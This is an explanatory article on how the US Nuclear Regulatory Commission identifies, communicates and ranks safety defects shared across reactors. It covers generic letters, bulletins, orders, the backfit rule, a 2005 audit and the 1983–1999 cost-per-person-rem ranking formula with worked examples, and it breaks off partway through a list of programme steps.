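# Generic safety issues and generic letters in US nuclear regulation

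## How US reactors come to share defects, and who regulates them

In US nuclear regulation, a generic issue is a safety concern that may affect the design, construction or operation of several or all nuclear power plants and may call for new requirements or guidance. Such issues range from cracked pipes and brittle steel to mistaken assumptions about how a pump would get its water after an accident. Finding one at a single plant gives engineers a reason to check others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, has run a programme for generic issues since the 1970s. It uses documents such as generic letters to ask many plants at once for information or action.

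The United States had 94 operating reactors at 54 plants in 28 states as of March 2026, with an average age of about 44 years, according to *U.S. nuclear industry* by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics. Some tallies reach 95. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* attributes the difference to Palisades in Michigan, which is back under NRC oversight after a closure but has not restarted. By 30 November 2026 its owner had loaded fuel and the reactor was in cold shutdown, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

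### The two reactor types

Every commercial reactor in the United States uses heat from nuclear fission to make steam, which turns a turbine. In early 2025 the NRC counted 63 pressurized-water reactors (PWRs) and 31 boiling-water reactors (BWRs).

A PWR keeps its reactor water under such high pressure that it exceeds 260 °C without boiling, according to the NRC. This water, the primary coolant, circulates in a closed loop and heats a separate supply of water, which boils. *Pressurized Water Reactor (PWR) Systems*, a chapter of the NRC's training manual, describes the reactor vessel as a steel cylinder with a rounded bottom and a removable top head. The vessel holds the fuel, and the control rods pass through the head. The vessel is made of manganese-molybdenum steel, with a layer of stainless steel protecting the surfaces that touch the coolant. The outside lacks this layer because coolant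 does not reach it in normal service. But the coolant contains boric acid, since boron absorbs neutrons and so helps control the reaction, and a leak can leave that acid on the bare steel. Radiation from the fuel also changes the vessel's strength over the years, so operators keep samples of the vessel material inside it, close to the core, and remove some at intervals for testing.

The coolant flows from the vessel to the steam generators, large heat exchangers that contain thousands of thin tubes. The hot coolant runs inside the tubes and the feedwater boils around them, so the tube walls separate the radioactive water from the steam that goes to the turbine. As the feedwater boils, its impurities stay behind and become concentrated, and the deposits can damage the tubes. The pressurizer is a tank of water and steam with heaters and sprays that hold the system at the right pressure. If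 the pressure gets too high, its relief valves open and let steam out.

A BWR has no steam generators. The NRC's *Boiling Water Reactors* describes very pure water rising through the core, where part of it turns to steam. The steam passes through two stages of moisture separation at the top of the vessel and goes straight to the turbine. Pumps send the remaining water back through the core, and in most BWRs part of that flow leaves the vessel and returns through large recirculation pipes. The NRC notes that the early BWR/2 line lacks the jet pumps that later models have inside the vessel. A suppression chamber below or around the reactor holds a pool of water that condenses escaping steam and can supply the emergency pumps.

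Both types sit inside a concrete and steel containment with walls three to five feet thick. According to the NRC, both also depend on electricity for emergency cooling, which comes from the grid when available and otherwise from on-site diesel generators.

### How a core comes to harm

Control rods stop the fission within seconds, but the radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat. They produce roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and still about 1 per cent some hours later, which is tens of megawatts in a large reactor. Water has to carry that heat away. Otherwise, the water around the fuel boils off, the metal tubes that hold the fuel overheat and react with steam to make hydrogen, and the fuel begins to melt. This is called core damage, and it leaves the containment as the last barrier. If the containment holds, core damage need not harm anyone outside.

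In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a broken pipe or a relief valve stuck open drains water from the cooling system faster than the normal systems can replace it. Emergency pumps then inject water. In a PWR, they draw first from a storage tank and, when it runs low, from the spilled water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment. BWR pumps can draw on the suppression pool. Strainers in the sump and the pool hold back debris, so long-term cooling after a large break depends on dirty water getting through them to the pumps.

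### Why separate plants have the same faults

Power companies ordered most of these plants one at a time, so the plants differ. The EIA calls each reactor unique, with its own personnel and equipment, and the NRC counts about 80 designs among the 94 reactors. According to an older textbook chapter, *Pressurized-Water Reactors*, details differ even between reactors from the same manufacturer.

Much of the variety is in size and layout. Three companies, Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, built nearly all the PWRs, and General Electric supplied the BWRs now running. The NRC training chapter shows Westinghouse plants with two, three or four cooling loops and 121, 157 or 193 fuel assemblies, but the same kinds of component. It lists seven Babcock & Wilcox units, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, the three at Oconee in South Carolina and Three Mile Island 1. All seven have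 177 fuel assemblies and the same unusual steam generator, in which the coolant runs straight from top to bottom. Five of them remain on the NRC's *List of Power Reactor Units*, so a weakness in that steam generator would concern far fewer reactors than a weakness in the vessel steel, which would concern reactors from different makers.

Defects spread most obviously through materials. Designers chose from a short list of alloys with a good record and a place in the engineering codes, and once a code allows a metal or welding method, any plant can use it. Plants also share suppliers, so if a firm sells flawed valves, cable or fire insulation to forty plants, all forty have the flaw. Errors in safety analysis spread less visibly. If engineers accept a rule of thumb for how much debris reaches a strainer, plants with quite different strainers can all rely on the same wrong number. Companies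 also copy each other's water chemistry, maintenance intervals and inspection methods, so a method that misses cracks at one plant misses them at the rest.

Stress corrosion cracking best illustrates how reactors come to share defects. It occurs only when a susceptible metal is under tensile stress in a corrosive environment. The stress can come from the load on the part or remain in the metal after welding, and the environment can be hot water with a little oxygen or a trace of impurity. Cracks may take years to start and can then grow deep with hardly any visible loss of metal. Removing any one of the conditions stops the process, so engineers can replace the alloy, relieve the stress or change the water. Reactors with the same alloy, welds and water are all at risk, but they do not all crack in the same year because their temperature, age and local stress differ. The first plant to find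 cracks gives the others a warning, which helps only if they inspect their own reactors.

### Independent and common-cause failures

Safety systems rely on spare equipment. Suppose that a plant needs one emergency pump and has two, and that each fails to start once in a hundred demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as the wrong lubricant in each or a blockage in a strainer that feeds them both. Each pump taken alone is as reliable as before. The shared cause now strikes once in a thousand demands, and to this one adds the small chance that both pumps fail separately:

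0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011, or about one in 900.

The pair is eleven times as likely to fail as first calculated. Adding a third pump of the same kind hardly helps, because the shared cause keeps the risk at about one in a thousand. If the pumps failed independently, the third would reduce the risk to one in a million. When one cause disables several components, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The usual defences are equipment of a different make, physical separation and different maintenance crews.

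Two reactors at different plants with the same bad pump do not normally fail on the same day, because each needs its own accident to expose the fault. The defect raises the risk at each reactor, and the expected number of accidents across the fleet is the sum of those risks. But a single failed test is evidence about dozens of reactors, and all of them may need the repair while they supply close to a fifth of the country's electricity.

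### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) extends the pump calculation to a whole plant. Analysts begin with events that could start an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of grid power, and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they trace which systems must then work and what follows if one fails. They calculate each system's chance of failure from the failure rates of its parts, allowing for common causes and human error. Multiplying the starting event's frequency by the probability of each later step in a sequence gives the frequency of that sequence. If a certain pipe break happened once in a thousand years (an invented figure) and core damage followed whenever both pumps failed, the sequence would have a frequency of one in ten million per year with independent pumps and about one in 900,000 per year with the shared cause.

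The core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year, calculated by adding the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage. A fleet of 94 reactors would average one such accident in roughly a thousand years at a CDF of one in 100,000, or one in about a century at a CDF of one in 10,000. These estimates let the NRC compare different kinds of defects, and its *Generic Issues Program Current and Historical Procedures* describes how the staff used estimates of risk and cost to rank generic issues from 1983 to 1999.

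PRA is weakest at assessing generic defects. Common-cause failures are rare, so there is little data for estimating their rates. The calculation also omits any failure that no analyst has thought of. If every plant's PRA relies on the same overly optimistic assumption, the risk estimates will agree but all be too low.

### The regulator, the licensee and the owners groups

Congress established the NRC in 1974. The agency regulates reactors, nuclear materials and waste, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. Up to five commissioners head it. Its Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation deals with operating plants, and its Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research manages the generic issues programme. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of outside experts, reviews the staff's analyses.

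The licensee, the company that holds a plant's operating licence, is responsible for its safety and carries out any fix the NRC imposes. Under the NRC's *Generic Issues Program* (2015), the internal directive for handling these issues, licensees carry out the required actions and NRC staff inspect to verify them. Under the older procedures, according to the NRC, licensees normally modified their plants without submitting the plans for prior review, then certified in writing that they had finished. By its own figures, the NRC spent about 5,960 hours on inspection and assessment at each reactor in fiscal year 2024, roughly what three people work in a year, which is little for the size of a plant. Most defects will therefore become known only if the licensee's staff find and report them.

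Licensees with similar reactors form owners groups, associations that pay for shared analysis and negotiate with the NRC on their members' behalf. A group can commission one set of tests on a cracking alloy or a strainer, instead of twenty companies each commissioning their own, and the NRC can review one report. The industry also has a common framework for ageing materials. A bulletin from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, offers companies a way to screen changes to the shared technical reports so that some changes need no NRC approval. Such sharing is efficient, but an error in a joint report reaches every plant that relies on it. Because owners groups also represent the companies that would pay for a remedy, the NRC has reason to check the groups' estimates of how urgent it is.

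### Section 210 and the definition of a generic issue

On 8 October 1976 the Commission told its staff to draw up a plan for resolving generic issues, with schedules, priorities and staffing. Congress made a plan compulsory in December 1977, when it added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The section, which the NRC reprints in its directive, requires the Commission to develop a plan for specifying and analysing "unresolved safety issues relating to nuclear reactors" and to take any action needed to correct them. The plan was due in Congress by 1 January 1978, with progress reports every year after that, but Section 210 set no deadline for the corrections. Congress later rescinded the annual reporting requirement, though the NRC (2018) still described a twice-yearly report to Congress in an October 2018 brochure.

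The law did not define "unresolved safety issue", so the NRC did. Such an issue affects a number of plants, raises important questions about whether existing safety requirements are adequate, has no final resolution yet, and involves conditions "not likely to be acceptable over the lifetime of the plants affected". The last condition recognizes that a defect can be tolerable for some years but not for forty, so the NRC lets plants run while it studies the problem.

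"Generic issue" is the wider category, and between 1983 and 1999 the programme processed about 836 of them, by the NRC's count. Since the revision of 2015 the NRC admits an issue to the formal programme only if it meets all seven of these criteria:

1. It affects public health and safety, the common defence and security, or the environment (as regards radiation).
2. It applies to two or more facilities, licensees or holders of other NRC approvals.
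3. No other NRC programme, and no existing regulation, policy or guidance, is already dealing with it.
4. New or revised regulation, policy or guidance can resolve it.
5. The staff can determine its risk or safety significance in a timely manner, without long-term study or experiments.
6. It is well defined, discrete and technical.
7. Its resolution may involve review, analysis or action by licensees or other approval holders.

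An earlier version of the criteria, in the NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, also had seven parts but gave the industry a larger role. It included voluntary industry initiatives among the possible solutions and excluded any issue that such an initiative could readily settle. The 2015 criteria do not mention such initiatives.

The third and fifth criteria exclude many serious problems, namely defects that the NRC is already pursuing by generic letter or order and defects whose danger only years of research could establish. If the responsible office finds an immediate safety concern, the issue leaves the programme and that office acts under its own procedures. Otherwise, the office must justify in writing why the affected plants may keep operating in the meantime. The NRC brochure therefore distinguishes a capitalised "Generic Issue", which has met the seven criteria, from a "generic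 issue", which affects more than one facility and may never have entered the programme.

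## The NRC's instruments, from information notices to orders

The NRC can use the same documents to deal with a shared defect whether or not the defect enters the formal programme. Four of them are generic communications, which go to a whole class of licensees: the information notice, the regulatory issue summary, the generic letter and the bulletin. (Separate advisories carry security warnings.) The NRC cannot use any of these to compel a repair, but it can do so by order or by rule. It can also demand information under its regulation 10 CFR 50.54(f). The table below follows the NRC's programme directive (2009) for the generic communications.

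| Instrument | What triggers it | Does the public comment first? | Must licensees reply? | Can it compel a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | A recent event or research result | No | No | No |
| Regulatory issue summary | A staff position, or an industry solution that the NRC endorses | Sometimes | No | No |
| Generic letter | A technical issue at many plants | Yes | Yes | No |
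| Bulletin | A significant issue of great urgency | No | Yes | No |
| 50.54(f) letter | A need for facts to decide whether a licence should change | Only if it forms part of a generic letter | Yes, on oath | No |
| Order | A need for binding action by particular licensees | No, but the licensee can request a hearing | As the order specifies | Yes |
| Rule | A need for a lasting requirement | Yes, with rare exceptions | As the rule specifies | Yes |

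### Information notices and regulatory issue summaries

A branch chief, a first-line manager, can approve an information notice. The notice cannot interpret a regulation or request anything, but the NRC expects licensees to check whether the problem it describes could arise at their plants. In January 2026, the agency sent one about the deterioration of a carbon-fibre composite that plants use to repair pipes, according to NRC's *Information Notices*.

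The NRC introduced the regulatory issue summary in 1999 as a separate document for matters that require no action. The staff use it to announce a technical position, endorse an industry solution or invite volunteers for a trial. They normally seek public comment before endorsing a solution. A summary may ask licensees for information, but replying is voluntary.

### Generic letters

In a generic letter, the NRC can request information, analyses, repairs or new commitments by a set date. The staff usually discuss the issue with the industry beforehand, then publish a draft for at least 30 days of comment. Licensees must answer in writing, but they may decline a requested repair or propose another.

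A generic letter does not itself amend a plant's licence or change its licensing basis, the requirements and commitments that apply to that plant. The NRC's *Revisions to the Generic Communications Program* (1999) states that "only a rule or order can impose requirements". However, the licensee's reply can have more legal effect than the letter. If a licensee promises a repair in writing, the NRC can later hold it to that promise without having to show that the repair is worth its cost.

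Licensees have also felt pressure to comply with NRC requests before committing to do so. In 1998 a Senate committee complained of "generic communications that reactor operators feel obligated to follow". The NRC acknowledged this perception, and its internal procedures require staff to review requested actions as if they might be new requirements.

Generic Letter 2016-01 shows how long the process can take. Plants store used fuel under water in pools, and many rely on panels containing boron to prevent a chain reaction there. Engineers first saw signs of serious trouble with one panel material, Boraflex, in the 1980s, and the NRC sent a generic letter about it in 1996. According to the NRC's *Issuance of Generic Letter 2016-xx* (2016), the staff later found damage in two other materials and weaknesses in how licensees monitored the panels.

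The staff published a draft of the new letter in March 2014 and received 39 comments from 11 organisations, most of them about the burden of replying. In response, they extended the deadline for replies from 90 to 210 days and made clear that they wanted no new analyses. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked for clearer, tiered requirements, so the final version required the most from plants that relied on the materials with the worst record. The NRC issued the letter on 7 April 2016. Licensees had to reply under 50.54(f), but the letter required no other action.

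### Bulletins and 50.54(f) letters

The NRC can issue a bulletin quickly because it skips public comment and, if necessary, leaves internal review until afterwards. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Generic Communications Program* (2005) gives two examples. After a cavity was discovered in the Davis-Besse vessel head in March 2002, the NRC issued an information notice within five days and a bulletin after 11. In 1992, it issued a bulletin 17 days after a patient's death and one day after learning of a second fault in a type of radiation therapy equipment. A bulletin may request short-term protective steps but not long-term action.

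Section 50.54(f) lets the NRC require a licensee to submit written statements, under oath or affirmation, so that the Commission can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. The section is a condition of every operating reactor licence, so a licensee that ignores a request violates its licence. The NRC can send the request as a separate letter or include it in a bulletin or generic letter. The request does not require the licensee to make repairs.

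The industry argued in the 1990s that the NRC cited 50.54(f) too often and made minor questions seem urgent. In 1999 the NRC agreed that generic letters would require answers under oath only when it could not get the information by other means, while bulletins would continue to require them. The staff must also show that the safety significance of the issue justifies the burden of each request. The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more respondents. The budget office has given the NRC standing clearances so that urgent requests need not wait.

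### Orders and rules

The NRC can use an order to modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or to make a licensee stop a practice. It can make the order effective immediately, and the licensee can contest it at a hearing. A single order can cover a whole class of reactors. In 2003, for example, Order EA-03-009 required vessel-head inspections at PWRs. TRTR's *open generic communications*, a list for operators of research and training reactors, includes a more recent example, a February 2025 order that removed the expiry dates from some of their licences.

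A rule changes the regulations and applies to everyone within its scope, including future licensees. The NRC normally publishes a proposal, considers the comments and adopts a final text. This often takes years, so an order is better suited to an urgent repair.

### The backfit rule

A backfit is a change that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already approved. The backfitting rule, 10 CFR 50.109 (eCFR, *Backfitting*), covers changes to equipment, design, procedures and organisation. It applies whether a change results from a new regulation or from a new staff interpretation of an old one, so the NRC cannot avoid the rule by reading its existing regulations more strictly.

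Ordinarily, the NRC must show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at the plant. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", but a change with a trivial benefit fails the test even if it is cheap. The staff may consider the risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of a shutdown and any danger from making the plant more complicated.

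The NRC can require a change regardless of cost if it is necessary for compliance or adequate protection. The compliance exception applies when a plant does not meet its licence, the NRC's rules or orders, or the licensee's own written commitments. "Adequate protection" is the minimum level of safety that the law requires, and the Commission must impose any backfit necessary to reach it. A further exception lets the Commission redefine what level of protection is adequate. The NRC must document its reasons in all these cases, though it may act first if the danger is immediate. Cost can still influence the choice among methods that achieve the required result.

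If a licence requires two working emergency pumps and inspectors find that one would fail in an accident, the licensee must correct the fault whatever it costs. If both pumps work and the NRC wants a third for extra safety, the NRC must normally show that the added safety justifies the cost.

In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled, in a lawsuit brought by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, that the NRC could weigh costs only for measures beyond adequate protection. The agency adopted a revised rule in 1988, which was substantially unchanged ten years later, according to the NRC (1998).

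Much therefore depends on how the staff classify a defect. The industry complained in 1998 that excessive use of the compliance exception "can subvert the discipline intended by the rule". The NRC responded that it would give its managers a simplified estimate of costs and benefits even in compliance cases. Adequate protection leaves more room for judgement, because it has no general numerical definition. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, the NRC ordered reliable containment vents at some BWRs on grounds of adequate protection. In 2013 it ordered vents that would also work during a severe accident, and justified them as a substantial safety gain worth the cost.

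### The Committee to Review Generic Requirements

The Committee to Review Generic Requirements is a group of senior NRC managers who check whether proposals comply with the backfit rule. It advises the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's top staff official. The staff must show the committee what they propose, the evidence for it, how it relates to the NRC's safety goals, and either a backfit analysis or the grounds for an exception. The committee reviews a generic letter before and after public comment, although it can waive the first review. It also checks regulatory issue summaries for wording that might look like a new requirement. The committee requested minor edits to Generic Letter 2016-01 and concluded that the letter was not a backfit.

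The committee conducted one complex review between June 2025 and May 2026, according to the NRC's *Annual Report on the Review Activities of the Committee* (2026). In a complex review the staff present their proposal formally, whereas the committee settles routine matters by email. This proposal came from the NRC's work on Executive Order 14300, a presidential order of May 2025 to reform the agency, rather than from a newly discovered defect. It would limit the NRC's power to demand changes by removing increased standardization as a reason to alter a certified reactor design. It would also make it easier for licensees to change such designs during construction. The committee endorsed these changes, which were part of a wider licensing rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026.

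### Suppliers' duty to report defects

Under 10 CFR Part 21, companies that build, operate or supply nuclear facilities must report defects in safety-related parts and services that could create a substantial safety hazard. A company normally has 60 days to evaluate a suspected defect and must send the NRC an interim report if it needs longer. Once it confirms the defect, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer. It must then notify the NRC within two days and send a written report within 30.

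The written report must include the number and location of the defective parts, so one report can alert the NRC to every plant that bought them. If a supplier cannot judge the danger because it does not know how its customers use a part, it must inform them within five working days so that they can evaluate the danger themselves. Directors and responsible officers who knowingly fail to report can face civil penalties.

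Plants also use ordinary commercial parts after inspecting or testing them for safety-related service, a process called commercial-grade dedication. The company that does the dedication becomes responsible for reporting defects under Part 21. In December 2025 the NRC issued an information notice on lessons from its inspections of this process. Part 21 works better for parts that arrive defective, such as a bad batch of valves, than for an alloy that met its specification but cracked twenty years later.

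### Running a plant with a known defect

A defect does not automatically require a shutdown. The technical specifications, which are part of the licence, list the safety equipment that must be operable, meaning able to perform its safety function. If an emergency diesel generator is inoperable, for example, the licensee commonly has 72 hours to restore it before having to begin shutting down the reactor, though some plants have longer limits.

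Equipment can also be damaged yet operable. A pipe with a shallow crack may still withstand accident loads, and the licensee's engineers must assess whether it would. NRC inspectors can challenge their conclusion. If the pipe is operable, the plant may keep running, but the licensee must correct the defect on a schedule that reflects its importance to safety.

Until it makes the permanent repair, the licensee may lower the risk with temporary steps called compensatory measures. It might send someone to patrol a room with a faulty fire barrier, or train operators to start a pump by hand. These measures often replace a passive barrier or automatic system with people, who can make mistakes.

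The case for continued operation often rests on safety margins. In 2016 the NRC argued that damaged panels in fuel pools were not an imminent hazard because the limits included margins and licensees' calculations used cautious assumptions. It had seen no loss of material large enough to use up those margins. But it also reported that some licensees had violated its requirements and that some monitoring methods did not fully account for measurement uncertainty. This made it harder to know how much margin remained.

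### The 2005 audit

In 2005 the NRC's Inspector General found that the agency had issued some communications outside its own procedures. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the security office began sending "safeguards advisories" because its managers thought the normal process was too slow. The auditors examined 65 security advisories and found that 40 did more than provide information. Some requested action, and about one in seven contained what looked like requirements. The safeguards advisories had bypassed the required reviews, and those sent up to mid-May 2005 lacked the budget office's control number, so licensees had grounds to ignore the requests in them.

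The NRC objected that generic communications could not impose enforceable requirements. The NRC Office of the Inspector General accepted the legal point and changed "enforce" to "pursue" in its report, but maintained that licensees could reasonably read some advisories as mandatory. The NRC also said that its lawyers had reviewed the advisories since at least 2003, but its staff told the auditors that this had not always happened.

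The audit also found that central tracking stopped once the NRC had issued a document. Individual project managers then tracked replies in several unconnected databases, so senior managers had no single record of which plants had acted. The staff had nevertheless told the Commission that generic communications were effective. They had planned to examine six to ten bulletins and generic letters, but could not agree on which mattered most and looked at only one generic letter and one regulatory issue summary. The staff checked these at 12 plants, but the auditors concluded that two documents were too few to judge the whole programme.

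The Inspector General recommended that the NRC bring security advisories into the formal programme, address their control numbers, track every communication until it was closed and develop a sound way to measure effectiveness. The NRC generally agreed. Its 2009 directive included the advisories, required an agency-wide tracking system and called for an effectiveness review after each bulletin or generic letter.

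### How often the NRC uses these instruments now

Generic Letter 2016-01 appears to be the latest generic letter. The NRC's index, *Generic Letters*, lists none after 2016 and states that there were none from 2017 to 2022, though the page was last updated in March 2023. Generic letters had already become rare, and the NRC issued them in only seven years from 2000 to 2016.

The latest entry in the NRC's *Bulletins*, last updated in March 2024, is a 2012 bulletin on a design weakness in plants' electric power systems (Bulletin 2012-01). By contrast, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #10* counts 11 new bulletins and seven supplements in 1988.

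The NRC still uses the milder documents. It issued five regulatory issue summaries in 2025 and five more by late May 2026, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries*. Most dealt with scheduling or administration. The numbering of information notices reached at least six in 2025, and the NRC had issued two more by 12 February 2026, one of them about medical care.

The NRC can pursue shared defects through inspections, orders or an industry programme that it endorses, without issuing a bulletin or generic letter. The decline in bulletins and generic letters therefore does not necessarily mean that reactors have fewer shared defects.

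## Ranking generic safety issues by risk and cost

The NRC cannot study every shared defect at once, so it must choose which to pursue first. From 1983 to 1999, its staff ranked them with a formula that compared the cost of a fix with the radiation dose the fix would prevent. They published the method and rankings in *A Prioritization of Generic Safety Issues* (NUREG-0933, 1984) and issued supplements for decades.

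### From categories to a formula

The NRC staff tried four other systems first. According to the NRC's *Appendix G* to NUREG-0933, in 1977 they sorted issues into four categories of importance, from "significant" to "little or no importance". Early in 1978 they sorted them again by type. Later that year they first tried risk assessment, with four categories that ran from potentially high risk to no direct relevance to risk. In early 1979 they switched to a points system, which scored each issue on its safety and environmental significance, deadline pressure, its effect on licensing, and whether the fix concerned existing or future plants.

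In March 1979 the core of Three Mile Island 2 in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident raised many new generic issues, and the staff decided that the points system was too subjective to rank them. They sent the Commission a quantitative method in 1981 and a refined version in 1983, which the Commission approved that December.

The ranking did not cover the most serious problems, because the NRC normally issued a bulletin or an order when a defect called for immediate action. The ranking also left out the "unresolved safety issues" that the NRC reported to Congress under Section 210, since these already had high priority. The staff periodically reviewed the top-ranked issues to see whether any should also be classed as unresolved safety issues.

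### The formula

The staff calculated a ratio, R, for each issue:

R = C / (N × F × T × D)

- C is the total cost, in dollars, of developing the solution and carrying it out at every affected plant.
- N is the number of reactors affected.
- F is the reduction in accident frequency, in accidents per reactor-year.
- T is the average remaining life of those reactors in years, based on the original 40-year licence.
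- D is the dose to the public from one such accident, in person-rem.

A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, which is the average dose in rem multiplied by the number of people exposed. The denominator of R is the total dose that the fix should avert, so R is the cost in dollars per person-rem averted. A lower R means the fix should avert more dose per dollar.

The NRC hired the Pacific Northwest Laboratory to estimate F. *Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issue Prioritization Information Development* (Andrews, Gallucci and colleagues, 1983) describes how the laboratory's analysts took the risk equations for a representative plant, changed the failure rates that a fix would improve and recalculated the risk. An issue took them two or three staff-weeks. They used Oconee 3 to represent PWRs and Grand Gulf 1 to represent BWRs. Using one plant for each reactor type saved time, but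 Oconee 3 was an odd choice because it is one of the few Babcock & Wilcox plants, which have unusual steam generators.

For D, the staff used standard estimates for different sizes of release. For PWR accidents that melt the core, these ranged from 2,300 person-rem to 5.4 million person-rem. The NRC assumed that 340 people per square mile, or about 2.7 million in total, lived within 50 miles of the plant. It used the weather of Moline, Illinois, and assumed that nobody would evacuate and that the authorities would keep contaminated food off the market.

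C included the cost of the NRC's work, at $100,000 per person-year, and the industry's spending on design, equipment, installation and maintenance. If a plant had to shut down for the work, the staff added $300,000 a day for replacement electricity. They could also subtract the savings from avoiding an accident (up to about $2 billion for the loss of a plant) multiplied by the reduction in accident frequency.

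### The thresholds before and after 1993

The staff ranked each issue HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or DROP. A HIGH rank called for strong efforts towards the earliest practical solution, and a MEDIUM rank called for work over the following years that did not interfere with HIGH issues. The staff stopped work on issues ranked LOW or DROP, but periodically reviewed the LOW ones for new information.

In mid-1993 the NRC made it harder for an issue to rank HIGH on risk alone. The table compares the new thresholds with the older ones in the NRC's *Appendix C*. The older thresholds refer to large-scale core melts, while the newer ones refer to core damage.

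| Reduction in frequency per reactor-year | Rank before mid-1993 | Rank after mid-1993 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | HIGH |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | HIGH | HIGH if R is below the dollar limit, otherwise MEDIUM |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | HIGH or MEDIUM | MEDIUM if R is below the limit, otherwise LOW |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | MEDIUM or LOW | LOW if R is below the limit, otherwise DROP |
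| Less than 1 in 10 million | DROP | DROP |

The Commission raised the dollar limit from $1,000 to $2,000 per person-rem on 18 September 1995. The 1993 change had raised the threshold for an automatic HIGH tenfold but left the bottom of the scale unchanged. According to the NRC, the old thresholds had included too much margin for uncertainty, and the staff had spent effort on issues that produced no safety improvement.

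### A worked example

Suppose that a fix would benefit 70 reactors with an average of 25 years left, and would reduce the frequency of a serious accident by 2 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or one in 50,000. Suppose also that the accident would give the public 2.7 million person-rem, the NRC's estimate for its fourth category of PWR release. With 2.7 million people nearby, that is an average of about one rem each. The fix would avert:

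70 × 0.00002 × 25 = 0.035 accidents

0.035 × 2,700,000 = 94,500 person-rem

If the fix costs $100 million, R is about $1,060 per person-rem, which is below the $2,000 limit, so the issue ranks HIGH. If the fix costs $250 million, R is about $2,650 and the issue ranks MEDIUM. The rank changes when the fix costs $189 million.

Before mid-1993, the same issue would have ranked HIGH at either price because the frequency reduction exceeds one in 100,000. From then until September 1995, under the $1,000 limit, it would have ranked MEDIUM at either price.

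For an issue near the limit, the rank could also depend on how the staff credited the avoided loss of a plant. Avoiding an expected 0.035 accidents at $2 billion each would save $70 million, which would reduce the net cost of the more expensive fix to $180 million and put it back under the limit. But if the staff discounted that saving at 7 per cent a year, as they did other future costs, it would shrink to about $33 million and the issue would stay MEDIUM.

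### Fleet totals and a probable misprint

Because risks add up across a fleet, the older thresholds included two totals for all affected reactors. An issue ranked HIGH if a fix would avert more than 50,000 person-rem over the reactors' remaining lives, or more than 5 × 10⁻⁴ core melts a year (one in 2,000 years). A fix that averted just over 500 person-rem at each of 100 reactors would meet the first threshold.

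There was also a dose limit for a single reactor, which the NRC now prints as "11000 person-rem". This is probably a misprint for 1,000. The fleet limit for core melts is 50 times the limit for one reactor, and the fleet limit for dose, 50,000 person-rem, is 50 times 1,000. If the limit were 11,000, five reactors could together exceed the fleet limit while each stayed below its own. The figure also lacks the comma that the list uses in "50,000", which suggests a stray digit, perhaps from the item's number. An older web copy from the NRC has the same figure. The choice of figure does not affect the example above. Its 1,350 person-rem per reactor exceeds 1,000 but not 11,000, and the issue exceeds the other three limits either way.

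After 1993 the staff still checked fleet totals when an issue affected more than 30 plants, and a fleet total could raise the rank. The example, with 70 reactors, would have needed this check. If the NRC raised the fleet limits tenfold, as it did the single-reactor limit, the example would have stayed in the same band.

### Uncertainty and double counting

The Pacific Northwest Laboratory's trial cases show how rough the inputs were. Andrews and colleagues estimated that making emergency diesel generators more reliable would avert 58,000 person-rem, with bounds of zero and 2.4 million. The fix would cost the industry and the NRC about $47 million. On the best estimate, R is about $800 per person-rem before any credit for avoided accidents. At the upper bound R is about $20, and at the lower bound the fix would avert no dose.

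In a second trial case, on operator training, the analysts' best estimate was that better training would reduce the public's dose by 150,000 person-rem and plant workers' dose by 230,000. The formula counted only the public dose, but the staff considered workers' doses separately and could adjust the rank by judgement.

Wide uncertainty also makes it risky to divide one average by another. Suppose a $50 million fix is equally likely to avert 1,000 or 100,000 person-rem. Dividing the cost by the average benefit gives about $990 per person-rem, but the two possible ratios, $50,000 and $500, average more than $25,000. The NRC warned its analysts about this.

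The staff dealt with uncertainty mainly by leaning towards caution, usually choosing a fairly high estimate of the risk. In cases of serious doubt, they gave an issue the highest reasonable rank, and they could take account of sharp disagreement among experts. They also used broad bands, so an error of a factor of two or three would often leave the rank unchanged. Even so, the NRC called the criteria and estimates "neither rigorous nor precise".

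According to an NRC transcript, a staff member told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that ranking was a first step, that it needed far less accuracy than imposing requirements would, and that the staff could correct any mistakes. This argument is more convincing for issues ranked too high, since further study would show that they did not matter. If the staff ranked an issue too low, they stopped studying it and would start again only after someone noticed new evidence.

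The NRC also admits that the estimates counted some risks more than once. Suppose an accident happens only if a pump fails and an operator then makes a mistake. Either a better pump or better training would prevent it. The staff assessed each issue separately, so both fixes got credit for preventing the same accident. Once licensees had made one fix, the other would reduce risk by less than its score implied. The overlap was worst for human error, which plays a part in almost every accident sequence. The estimated benefits of all the human-factors issues may have added up to twice the total risk from human error.

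### Six steps, and the meaning of "resolved"

Ranking was the second of the programme's six steps:

1. Identification: NRC staff, the advisory committee or others raised an issue.
2. Prioritization: the staff ranked it, and specialists elsewhere in the agency reviewed the analysis.
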